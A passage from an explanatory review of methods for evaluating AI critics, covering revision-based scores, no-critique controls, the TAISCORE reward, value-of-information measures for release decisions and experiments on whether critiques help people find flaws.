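| Repair rate from critiques | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The reviewer with the better warnings produced far fewer repairs, so an evaluator who saw only the repair rate would have concluded that its warnings were worse. The comparison can't show exactly what caused the difference, because the two set-ups differ in several ways. Placing the reviewer's advice in the solver's working text closed part of the gap, which suggests that how the advice is delivered matters.

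### Results from 2026

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) used a closed loop in which programs, rather than models, checked the revisions. One test used 1,080 responses to instructions that set a total of 1,664 precise requirements, such as word limits. A Gemini model wrote the critiques, and the model that had written each response revised it.

When the critic saw the response but not the instruction, revision fixed 90 requirements and broke 331, and the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the reviser to revise without a critique fixed 98 and broke 56, so counting only fixes would make the two conditions look almost the same.

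The researchers also found that the critic had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331 broken requirements. The reviser broke the other 146, which the critic had never mentioned, while editing something else. The closed-loop score counts both kinds of damage against the critic, although the second kind is partly due to the reviser's poor editing.

Critics that were given the relevant material did better, but not in every case. On school mathematics, the Gemini critic lowered accuracy by 2 points even though it was given the problem. Revisions based on its critiques corrected 23 wrong answers but made 29 correct ones wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5, given the same information, raised accuracy by 5.7 points. Its critiques also produced gains of 7.1 points on the instructions and 15.7 on factual questions.

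Both critics were weaker than the best models of late 2026. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but had them review their own choices instead of using a separate critic. Each problem asked for the best of four designs for a computer system that runs language models. A simulator recommended one, but the researchers had planted a flaw in the simulator that made its recommendation wrong in half the problems. After choosing, the model had to review its choice and name any flaw that mattered.

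Over 174 choices, the review led GPT-5.6 Sol to correct 31 errors and introduce 10, a net gain of 12 percentage points in accuracy. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a gain of 1 point. GPT-6 Astra, already one of the two most accurate models, improved mainly by returning to sound recommendations it had first rejected. Across all the models, about a quarter of the responses that correctly identified the flaw still chose the wrong design, and scoring only whether the critique named the flaw would have counted them as successes.

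Newer models can gain from a review, but they still turn some right answers into wrong ones. Measuring how much of the gain comes from the critique requires a control condition, because the review in Hwang and colleagues' test also gave models more time and a chance to open files they had skipped.

### What counts as a checker

The closed-loop score is only as good as the checker in step 4. The checker does not need a single right answer to compare against, but it must apply the same rule before and after revision.

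An answer key is the most dependable checker if the program can extract the answer, but it doesn't test the reviser's reasoning. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a weak model is asked how many digits follow the decimal point when 1/2¹⁰ is written out. It reaches the right answer, 10, through nonsensical reasoning. If the answer stays at 10 after revision, a critic that points out the bad reasoning scores no higher than one that approves it.

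Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected results. They suit revision well because a bug can be fixed in many ways, and the tests accept any program that behaves correctly on those inputs. They also make it easy to count how many working programs a reviser breaks. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and adding material from a second model raised the number it broke from 28 to 100. But the score doesn't change when a critique leads the reviser to fix a bug the tests don't cover, or when a revision introduces one.

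Essays and research reports have neither an answer key nor tests, so evaluators use a judge model. The judge's task is narrower when it has a trusted answer to compare against. In *HEUREKABENCH*, Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026) had GPT-4o break an AI agent's answer to a biology question into separate facts and compare them with a published finding. Adding a critic improved badly formed answers by up to 22% on this measure. The judge doesn't penalise extra claims unless they contradict the finding, so a revision could add other false claims without losing points.

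A judge is more prone to error without a trusted answer to check against. Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *CriticGen*, had GPT-5 score answers before and after revision, and found that 73.17% improved, 20.11% scored the same and 6.72% got worse. These figures are hard to interpret, partly because GPT-5 had also written the critiques and revisions used to train the system, so it was judging work modelled on its own. It also compared each pair of answers on one criterion at a time, so a revision that made an answer clearer but introduced a factual error could count as improved on clarity. The 6.72% therefore probably understates how often revision made answers worse.

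Random mistakes by the checker do less harm than systematic ones. If a judge marks one answer in ten wrongly at random, the 12-point gain of the bold and cautious critics shrinks to 9.6 points on average, and an evaluator with enough items would still detect it. If the judge gives longer answers higher marks, any critic that asks for more detail will appear to help, and collecting more items only makes the false result look more certain. Kumar and colleagues used programs as checkers for a related reason. They were studying the mistakes of judge models, and a judge marking the revisions could have repeated the mistakes that caused the damage.

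## Finding out whether the critique caused the improvement

Accuracy rose by 12 points with either the bold or the cautious critic, but the reviser might have gained some of those points just by rechecking its answers without a critique. An evaluator who credits the critic with the whole improvement may be rewarding a useless critique that a capable reviser ignored. Evaluators can also wrongly blame the critic when nothing improves, even though the advice was sound and the reviser couldn't carry it out.

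### Attributable gain

To avoid the first error, the evaluator has the same reviser work on the same drafts without a critique. The attributable gain is the improvement after a critique minus the improvement the same reviser makes without it. If S is the score of a piece of work and E is an average, as before:

attributable gain = E[S(revision with critique) − S(draft)] − E[S(revision without critique) − S(draft)]

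The draft's score appears in both terms and cancels, which leaves the average difference between the two revisions.

Kumar and colleagues tested a critic that couldn't see the instructions. Revision after its critiques broke 241 more requirements than it fixed, whereas revision without a critique fixed 42 more than it broke. Subtracting the second result from the first puts the critiques' effect at a net loss of 283 requirements, or 17% of the 1,664 in the test, compared with 241 before the subtraction.

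Kim and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks with its own automatic evaluator. Their reviser was Qwen3-8B, a small open model whose first drafts averaged 72.33 points. Three of the critics in the table below were copies of the same model, each trained with a different reward. TAISCORE is the reward the researchers designed.

| Feedback to the reviser | Gain over the draft | Gain minus the no-critique gain |
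|---|---|---|
| No critique | 0.97 | – |
| Generic advice, the same for every draft | 1.01 | 0.04 |
| TAISCORE critic's critique of a different draft | 0.55 | −0.42 |
| Untrained critic (gpt-oss-120B) | 1.49 | 0.52 |
| Critic trained on the quality of its critiques | 1.90 | 0.93 |
| Critic trained on the quality of the revisions | 2.11 | 1.14 |
| Critic trained with TAISCORE | 2.78 | 1.81 |

About a third of the TAISCORE critic's 2.78-point gain would have come without any critique, as would nearly two thirds of the untrained critic's 1.49. Subtracting the 0.97 points gained without a critique from every row keeps the ranking the same but changes the ratios between critics. The TAISCORE critic looks almost twice as useful as the untrained one by raw gain, but it is three and a half times as useful by attributable gain.

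The paper reports an advantage of 1.77 because it subtracts the gain from generic advice, the strongest of the three controls. Subtracting the gain from mismatched critiques would give 2.23. Mismatched critiques keep the critic's style and break only the link between critique and draft, so they are a good test of whether the specific advice matters. But the reviser did worse with a mismatched critique than with none, so part of the 2.23 comes from the harm done by mismatched critiques rather than the benefit of matched ones.

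### Larger critics and larger revisers

In a separate experiment on 1,000 WritingBench tasks, Kim and colleagues replaced a small critic with a larger one while keeping the draft and reviser the same. They then kept the draft and critique the same and used a larger reviser. A judge model rated each critique without seeing the revision, and rated how fully each revision followed its critique. The table shows scores on a 10-point scale, averaged over the paper's five comparisons of critics and four comparisons of revisers.

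| Change | Rated quality of the critique | How fully the reviser followed it | Gain over the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic, same reviser | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Larger reviser, same critique | no change | +1.29 | +0.39 |

Larger critics wrote better-rated critiques in all five comparisons, but the revisions were hardly any better. This may be because the reviser followed less of the larger critics' advice, as happened with one martial-arts story. The smaller critic suggested a few local changes, such as adding a rival and giving the mentor a bigger part, and the reviser made most of them. The larger critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending. The judge rated that critique higher (9.00 against 8.33), but the reviser adopted little of it, and the revision was rated lower for following the critique (3.50 against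 8.75).

Following less of a critique doesn't always make the revision worse, because partly following an ambitious critique can help more than fully following a modest one. Two of the revisers, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, followed the larger critic's advice less fully than the smaller critic's, but their revisions still gained slightly more from it.

The paper's objection to other work also applies to its own result for larger revisers. A larger model would probably improve a small model's draft even without a critique, and this experiment had no control for that. Larger revisers followed the advice more fully, which suggests that they made more use of it, but some of the 0.39 may come from ordinary writing skill.

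### A reward that reads the whole exchange

TAISCORE (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score) is meant to reward critics only for improvements they caused. A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, reads the instruction, the draft, the critique and the revision. It scores from 1 to 10 whether the critique is valid, whether the revision follows it, whether the targeted aspect improved, and whether both texts remain faithful to the instruction. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, the only one used as the reward.

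During training, the critic writes four critiques of each draft and the reviser applies each one separately. The training program subtracts the average of the four marks from each mark and divides the result by their standard deviation. Marks of 4, 6, 6 and 8 become −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so training makes critiques like the last one more likely and critiques like the first one less likely.

Kim and colleagues compared TAISCORE with two simpler rewards. For the outcome-only reward, the judge compares the revision with the draft without seeing the critique, and gives 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if the two are about equal and 0 if it is worse. For the critique-only reward, the judge rates the critique without seeing the revision. They used each critic to produce revisions, then trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the improved versions to its own drafts. The table shows how well the retrained model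 performed on writing tasks (WritingBench and two parts of HelloBench) and research reports (DeepResearch-Gym).

| Source of the critiques | Writing-Bench | HelloBench, open questions | HelloBench, long texts | Key points covered (%) | Key points contradicted (%, lower is better) | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.33 | 34.86 | 39.14 | 71.93 | 1.15 | 81.89 |
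| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 75.41 | 36.01 | 50.93 | 73.46 | 1.11 | 82.51 |
| Outcome-only critic | 75.63 | 35.35 | 45.14 | 74.37 | 1.12 | 82.38 |
| Critique-only critic | 75.18 | 35.51 | 49.75 | 74.19 | 1.14 | 82.32 |
| TAISCORE critic | 75.96 | 36.48 | 53.78 | 75.21 | 1.09 | 82.63 |
| TAISCORE, critic and reviser trained in turn | 76.72 | 39.84 | 54.62 | 76.14 | 1.03 | 83.15 |

TAISCORE beat both simpler rewards on all six measures. The outcome-only reward did slightly better than the critique-only reward on WritingBench and the research reports, but worse on both parts of HelloBench, by 0.16 points on open questions and 4.61 points on long texts. The difference on open questions is negligible, because repeated sets of answers had standard deviations of about 2.5. The difference on long texts could also be chance, since the standard deviations there were 2.48 and 4.32. Each standard deviation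 comes from three sets of answers by one trained model, and repeating the training might produce more variation.

It is also unclear whether TAISCORE outperformed the outcome-only reward because it assigns credit better. All four critiques in a group share a draft and a reviser, so the average gain the reviser would make without a critique is the same for all four, and subtracting the group mean removes it. The outcome-only reward therefore has much of the protection that a no-critique control provides. But its scale is much coarser. If all four revisions improve on the draft, all four critiques get a 1 and provide no training signal, whereas TAISCORE might give them 5, 6, 7 and 9. Testing an outcome-only reward on a 10-point scale would show how much of TAISCORE's advantage comes from reading the critique.

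To check the judge, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, a model from another company, mark 800 revisions with the same instructions. When both judges preferred one critique in a pair, they chose the same one 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They agreed on the best critique for 89.5% of drafts, but this measure is lenient because a tie for first place counted as agreement if any of the tied critiques matched.

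Three people also compared the retrained models' answers to 50 WritingBench prompts without knowing which model had written which. The majority preferred the TAISCORE-trained model to the original on 42 prompts and preferred the original on 3. The TAISCORE-trained model also beat the model trained with the untrained critic's help, by 35 to 7, but lost by 36 to 5 to the model produced by training critic and reviser in turn. These preferences among finished answers are clear, but they don't show that TAISCORE is better than the two simpler rewards, because nobody compared answers from the models trained with those rewards.

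TAISCORE's main weakness, which neither check removes, is that a judge infers the cause of an improvement from reading the critique. Suppose a story has no ending and the reviser would have added one unprompted. A critique that points out the missing ending can earn full marks, because it is valid, the revision follows it and the targeted aspect improves, even though its attributable gain is zero.

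Seeing the feedback can also change how a judge rates the result. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a strong model rewrote chatbot answers either with a user's feedback or from scratch. A reward model given only the user's original question preferred the answer written with feedback 19% of the time. When it was also given the feedback, that figure rose to 48%. The feedback may have clarified what the user wanted, or the reward model may have favoured answers that visibly responded to the complaint. The same ambiguity arises when judging critiques.

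Kim and colleagues' last experiment is stronger evidence that critiques need to suit the reviser. They trained three critics with TAISCORE, each for a different reviser, and used each critic to help train Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B scored 75.96 on WritingBench with the critic trained for it. With the critics trained for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, it scored 75.08 and 74.62, both below the 75.41 it reached with the untrained critic. A reviser also needs different critiques as it learns. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *No More Stale Feedback* that a critic frozen early in training becomes less useful as the reviser's typical mistakes change.

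### When sound feedback fails

An evaluator can test how often the reviser causes a failed revision by supplying the best possible feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct answer to each problem, and the full solution where one existed, and had it explain the reviser's mistakes. A program masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The revisers were Llama models and Claude 3.7, which were strong at the time, and each had up to ten rounds of feedback. They retried only wrong answers, so revision couldn't make a correct answer wrong.

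With detailed feedback, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, which was 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. This comparison is a useful control because it separates the value of the explanation from the value of a correct verdict and another attempt. But every model levelled off below its target accuracy, the level it would have reached by using all the feedback. Even the best models were 15–25% short on AIME and 3–8% short on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

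Another model, o4-mini, sorted Claude 3.7's remaining errors by cause. Depending on the dataset, it attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to the reviser's failure to use clear, accurate feedback. Human annotators checked a sample of its classifications and agreed with 96% of them.

Those figures probably overstate how much the revisers were to blame, because some of the feedback was vague. In one example that the paper classes as resistance, Llama-4-Scout chose wheat when asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The feedback was to review the historical timeline and identify the crop that came first. This indicated that wheat was wrong but gave little help to a model that couldn't already answer the question. The model chose wheat again, which was certainly unresponsive, though wheat is a defensible answer.

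*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed the vagueness from feedback by using requirements that a program can check, such as an exact word count. After each attempt, the program listed every remaining violation and, for length, the number of words to add or cut. Each of the 19 models had eight revisions to satisfy all the requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, and Qwen3 1.7B in 17.4%. The best current models have almost no trouble using feedback of this kind, although a word count is easier to correct than a conceptual mistake in a proof.

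A model's size alone didn't determine how well it could use the feedback. On the exact-length tasks, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 79.4% of the time, while Qwen3 32B, a model four times as large, succeeded only 30.0% of the time. When Llama 3.1 8B and three other models revised identical drafts, Llama's success rate was 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points higher than the others', so its advantage didn't come from better first drafts. Qwen3 1.7B succeeded on only 1.5% of the exact-length tasks, so a test that used it as the only reviser would show almost no benefit even from a perfect critic.

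### What the control has to match

Researchers learned much of this from early claims that language models could correct their own reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated several of those experiments with stricter controls. The models are now outdated, but the flaws the researchers found in the earlier experiments can affect any test of a critic.

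One flaw was using the answer key to decide when to stop revising. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on a set of commonsense questions. Without it, accuracy fell to 41.8% after two rounds, because the model abandoned so many right answers. Random guessing with the key would have done almost as well as the model did. The questions have five options, so guessing among those not yet tried would fix half the wrong answers in two attempts and raise accuracy to 87.9%.

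Another flaw was comparing methods that used unequal amounts of computation. Three copies of a model that debated each other's answers to school mathematics problems produced nine responses in total and reached 83.0% accuracy. A majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%, so the copies would have been more accurate if they had answered independently and voted.

Feedback can also appear to help only because it states the task more clearly than the first prompt did. In one writing task, the model had to use every concept on a list, but the prompt for the first draft didn't make this clear. When Huang and colleagues repeated the original experiment, self-correction raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they stated the requirement at the start, coverage was 81.8% in the first drafts and fell to 75.1% after self-correction.

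İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, used several controls at once. Three very small programming models had failed to solve 290 tasks in eight attempts each. They then got four more attempts under each of several conditions, and the results can be worked out from the reported differences:

| What the model saw | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Its failed program | 8 |
| The failed program and generic bullet points | 11 |
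| The failed program and facts from running its tests | 26 |
| Only the original task | 26 |

The model solved 15 more tasks with the test results than with generic bullet points in the same format, so the content of the results seems to have helped. But starting again from scratch worked just as well, so the test results apparently only undid the harm of showing the model its own broken code. This shows that feedback can beat a placebo and still not be worth using, although a tie on 26 tasks doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good, and larger models may behave differently.

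A later experiment, *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026), credited the content of feedback only if the feedback beat both no feedback and a placebo of the same form. Of 40 hard tasks, 10 were solved with prompts that included information about earlier errors and 12 with the placebo, so the feedback did not beat the placebo.

Comparing trained systems takes extra care, because training can improve the first draft as well as the revision. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write, critique and revise web pages. As a control, they trained another copy to revise without a critique. The scores below come from two tests of whether the pages work.

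| Test and system | First version | After revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebRise, no critique | 35.6 | 40.0 | +4.4 |
| WebRise, with critique | 39.1 | 41.5 | +2.4 |
| WebGen-Bench, no critique | 22.6 | 26.7 | +4.1 |
| WebGen-Bench, with critique | 34.2 | 38.9 | +4.7 |

The system with critiques finished ahead on both tests, by 12.2 points on WebGen-Bench. Most of that lead was already present in its first versions, before it had read any critique of them. Learning to critique may have taught it to write better pages, which is a separate benefit from reading a critique. Revision added about as much without critiques as with them, though the better first versions may have left less room for improvement. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to have the same trained reviser revise the same pages with and without critiques.

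### Designing a fair test

A sound test starts with a fixed set of drafts, including good ones that a critique might make worse. The same reviser then revises every draft under several conditions, with the same task instructions each time.

| Condition | What a comparison with it measures |
|---|---|
| No critique | the gain beyond a second look at the work |
| A critique of a different draft | whether the advice has to fit the draft |
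| A correct verdict with no explanation | whether the explanation adds anything |
| Fresh attempts at the same cost | whether the critique is worth paying for |
| A critique written with the answer in view | how much this reviser can gain from good feedback |

The first two are the essential controls. The last checks the reviser. If even that critique produces no gain, the test can't distinguish a good critic from a bad one. Critiques can also differ in both style and substance. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) describes a way to separate these for translation, by keeping the critic's score, main objection and recommendation fixed while varying the tone and the amount of supporting detail.

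Each condition needs several revisions of each draft, because a reviser given the same critique twice may succeed once and fail once. Suppose the reviser gets a problem right 60% of the time with a critique and 50% without. If the evaluator runs each condition once, the critique will appear to help on 30% of such problems, hurt on 20% and make no difference on the other half. For this reason, Meng and colleagues average three revisions for every critique. The person or model scoring the revisions should not see the critiques or be told which condition produced each revision.

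The evaluator should then repeat the test with several revisers, including the one that will use the critic in practice, and report the attributable gain for each. An average could hide the fact that only the strongest revisers can follow the critic's advice. If the critic is meant for one particular model, the gain for that model matters most, and the evaluator will have to measure it again when the model changes.

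## Scoring feedback that informs a decision

Some people use a critique to decide what to do with a piece of work, not to revise it, so the quality of a revision is the wrong outcome to measure for them. For example, an editor decides whether to publish an article, and a safety reviewer decides whether to release a program. Either may also escalate the case to someone with more time or expertise.

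Suppose an AI system writes a report that recommends a higher dose of a drug, based on a trial in which patients chose their own dose and the healthier ones chose the higher dose. A critic points out that the patients' health could explain the better results. The critic is right, but rewriting the report can't repair the trial. If the checker tests whether the report establishes the right dose, the report fails before and after revision, and the critique scores zero. But a hospital that rejects the report because of the critique may avoid harming its patients. A critique that improved the report's tables could raise a revision score without giving the hospital any reason to change its decision.

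### The value of information

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, described a better measure in *Information Value Theory* (1966). The value of information is the expected result of the best choice with a signal, minus the expected result of the best choice without it:

value = E[max E(u | s)] − max E(u)

Here, s is the signal, such as a critique, u is the result of a choice, and "max" means picking the choice with the best expected result. In the first term, the decision-maker can choose differently for each signal, while in the second they must make the same choice in every case.

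Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are faulty. Releasing a sound output gains 1, releasing a faulty one loses 10, and holding an output back gains 0. Without a critic, releasing 100 outputs would gain 80 and lose 200, so the best choice is to hold them all back, which gains 0.

A critic that flags 90% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones would flag 18 of the 20 faulty outputs and 8 of the 80 sound ones. Releasing the other 74 of the 100 outputs would gain 72 and lose 20, a net gain of 52. Releasing the flagged outputs would lose a net 172, so the best choice is to hold them. The critic is therefore worth 0.52 per output. A perfect critic would be worth 0.80, since the decision-maker could release all the sound outputs and nothing else.

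Accuracy would be misleading here. Releasing every output is the right decision 80% of the time but loses 1.2 per output, while holding every output is right only 20% of the time but loses nothing.

The table shows what happens when the critic still catches 90% of faulty outputs but raises more false alarms.

| Sound outputs flagged | Sound outputs released, per 100 outputs | Faulty outputs released, per 100 outputs | Value per output |
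|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 72 | 2 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 56 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 40 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Above 75%, the best choice is to hold everything, the same as without the critic. Lecture notes for *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois engineering course on decisions, give the general rule that information is worth nothing if it never changes the decision, and that its value can't be negative for someone who uses it perfectly.

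A critic's value depends partly on how many outputs are faulty. In the table, a critic that flags 90% of the faulty outputs and half the sound ones is worth 0.20 when 20% of outputs are faulty. If only 5% are faulty, releasing everything gains 0.45 per output, and the same critic is worth nothing because so many flagged outputs are sound that it is best to release them anyway.

The value of feedback also depends on the other options available. If an expert can settle any case for a fee of 0.3, having the expert check every output gains 0.50 per output without a critic. With the first critic, releasing the unflagged outputs and sending the flagged ones to the expert gains 0.52, so the critic adds only 0.02. If the fee falls below about 0.27, having the expert check everything is best and the critic adds nothing.

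All these figures assume that the critique gives only a verdict. A written explanation can add value by letting the reader check the warning. If explanations let a reader recognise all 8 false alarms without dismissing any true warnings, they would raise the critic's value from 0.52 to 0.60 per output. But an explanation can also mislead a reader, so measuring its actual value requires experiments with people.

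### Helping people find flaws

The best-known early experiments measured whether critiques help people find flaws, which is an intermediate step. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues asked people to list every flaw they could find in summaries that each covered one aspect of a longer text. Some reviewers worked alone, while others saw eight model-written critiques and could adopt or edit any of them. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, and from people who deliberately hid a flaw.

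Reviewers with the model's help found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time, although the biggest increase was in minor ones. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for unassisted reviewers, and gave them an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. The model could have had these effects just by making reviewers fussier. Reviewers also found 45% of the hidden flaws with help and 27% without, which is better evidence that the model helped. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged the reviewers' critiques too, and accepted 71% of the assisted ones as valid, about the same as the 73% they accepted from unassisted reviewers.

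None of these reviewers had to accept or reject a summary. The researchers first tried asking people to compare answers, which is closer to making a decision, but found that task harder to work with.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can detect flaws that it doesn't put into words. The model wrote two answers to the same question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. The first method picked the answer that the model estimated was less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, people judged whether each of the model's critiques was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the researchers picked the answer with the less serious flaw. If the first method picks better answers, the model's estimates contain information that its critiques leave out.

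The estimates did better for summaries and for a kind of logic puzzle, while the critiques did better for addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the estimates' advantage was about the same for small and large models. That advantage may not come from flaws the model could have named, because the model may have learned that a certain writing style tends to go with poor summaries. Still, someone who sees only the written critique may be missing useful information. Someone who sees only the estimate can't check the reasons behind it.

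### CriticGPT and the cost of invented problems

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of computer programs rather than summaries. They trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, and compared it with the contractors who normally rated ChatGPT's answers. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about fifty minutes on a review.

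The researchers used two sets of faulty programs written by ChatGPT. In one, contractors had inserted the bugs. In the other, the bugs were ChatGPT's own, and a human rater had already noticed them. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On ChatGPT's own bugs, raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the contractors' in 63% of comparisons.

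CriticGPT's critiques also included invented problems and trivial complaints far more often than people's did. In a third condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and had fewer invented problems and quibbles, though still more than those contractors wrote alone. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added any, so they probably helped mainly by removing CriticGPT's mistakes.

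Longer critiques caught more bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. The researchers could adjust this balance but didn't know which setting was best for training. When the critique informs a decision, the value of information can be used to choose a setting if someone can estimate how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the release example, catching one more percentage point of faulty outputs raises the value by 0.02, and one more point of false alarms lowers it by 0.008. A longer critique is therefore worthwhile if it adds fewer than 2.5 points of false alarms for each extra point of faults caught.

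McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases said the critique had found something that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters marked "flawless" answers down this far only 6% of the time. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and because nobody established whether those reviewers were right to change their minds.

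The experiment closest to a real decision is in the paper's appendix. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, only one of which passed its tests, and had twenty minutes to pick that one without running the code. An early critic's comments on both solutions did not help them significantly. The problems were so hard that the researchers had needed many attempts to get a passing solution, while the critic got only one attempt at each critique. The result doesn't contradict the bug-finding results, which came from easier programs, but success at finding bugs did not guarantee better decisions.

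The critics in both papers are obsolete, and a current model might well succeed on the programming task. Counting the flaws a critic finds still doesn't measure whether the reader makes a better decision.

### Planting flaws to know where they are

To measure how many flaws a critic misses, an evaluator has to know where the flaws are. Nobody has a complete list for difficult work, so researchers add known flaws to good work. McAleese and colleagues' contractors added a subtle bug to a program, then described it as though they had found it in a review. They also ran an existing critic on the altered program and aimed for bugs that it missed at least once in three tries. Raters agreed much more often about which critique was better when they had a description of the bug.

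The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than the natural ones, which raters had caught in ChatGPT's own code. Because it was trained mostly on inserted bugs, one version of CriticGPT learned to ignore kinds of error that were rare among them. The natural bugs weren't representative either, since they included only mistakes that a person had already noticed. Neither set measures how well a critic finds the natural mistakes that people miss, where it would be most useful.

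Like a reference critique, a list of planted flaws can be incomplete, because the original work may have other faults. Someone therefore has to check the critic's warnings about flaws that aren't on the list, as the people who wrote the misleading summaries for Saunders and colleagues did.

*Tampered ML* (2026) applies the method to plans for machine-learning research. A model compares two proposals that are identical except for one planted flaw. Leading models missed the flaw in many pairs, and their choices depended partly on which proposal came first. They also favoured specific, conventional procedures even when those procedures contained the flaw. The paper calls its accuracy figures optimistic because a real proposal may have several interacting weaknesses and has no nearly identical, sound version to compare it with.

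Test sets usually contain far more flaws than ordinary work, which makes a critic's warnings look more reliable than they will be in use. If half the items in a test are faulty, 90% of the warnings from the critic in the release example will be correct. That share falls to 69% when 20% of outputs are faulty, and to 16% when 2% are. An evaluator can correct for this by measuring detection and false-alarm rates separately, then using the fault rate expected in practice to calculate the critic's value. This correction assumes that real flaws are as easy to detect as planted ones.

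### When people follow bad advice

Howard's definition assumes that the reader makes the best possible use of the critique. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) makes the same assumption when it measures what AI advice adds to a person's existing information. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Amin, Bennouna and colleagues add a second term for how people actually behave:

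realised benefit = value the advice adds to what the person knows − loss from using it badly

When the loss is larger than the added value, advice makes decisions worse even if it contains useful information. One cause is correlation neglect, in which people treat two pieces of evidence as independent when both come from the same source.

Suppose a reader in the release example notices that an output cites a reputable study and lowers the estimated chance of a fault from 20% to 12%. Releasing an output is worthwhile only if that chance is below 1 in 11, or about 9%, so the reader should hold it. The critic then approves the output because of the same study, which gives the reader no new information. If the reader mistakenly counts the approval as new evidence of equal strength, the estimate drops to about 7% and the reader releases the output. The chance of a fault is still 12%, so the release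 has an expected loss of 0.32.

Recent experiments have found that an assistant's mistakes often mislead people, and that the form of the advice matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested ways to help people fact-check sentences written by Google's Gemini models, concentrating on 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about. When people saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences it had judged correctly and worse on those it had misjudged, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

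Showing only search results and quoted evidence worked better. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, the evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 61.5% without the evidence and 64.0% with it, a difference that could be chance. People seem to have judged the evidence for themselves. But after the pool of raters had gained more practice, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores lowered their accuracy.

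In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also found that a critic can help less than it seems to. They asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and let them question a language model that was right about three-quarters of the time. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but people would have scored 75% by accepting the model's first answer every time. Reading arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong but produced no significant gain overall.

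A second study gave 106 freelancers about twenty minutes to research each question online after reading a model's answer. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. For every wrong answer, experts thought at least one of those points could lead a non-expert towards the truth, but the freelancers with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

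These experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. People saw the model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model's preferred answer was right, but only 5.3 points, which was not significant, where that answer was wrong. People were mostly adopting good suggestions rather than catching bad ones. The model alone scored 37.7%, a negligible difference on 122 test questions.

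Jain's and Xu's teams also tested an escalation rule that accepts the AI's answer when the AI is confident and asks people otherwise. On the fact-checking task, the rule raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people had the evidence. On Xu and colleagues' wider range of tasks, it added only 0.4 points, even though people were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of all items. GPT-5-mini was about equally confident whether it was right or wrong, so its confidence was no help in choosing which cases to escalate.

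### Choosing what to count

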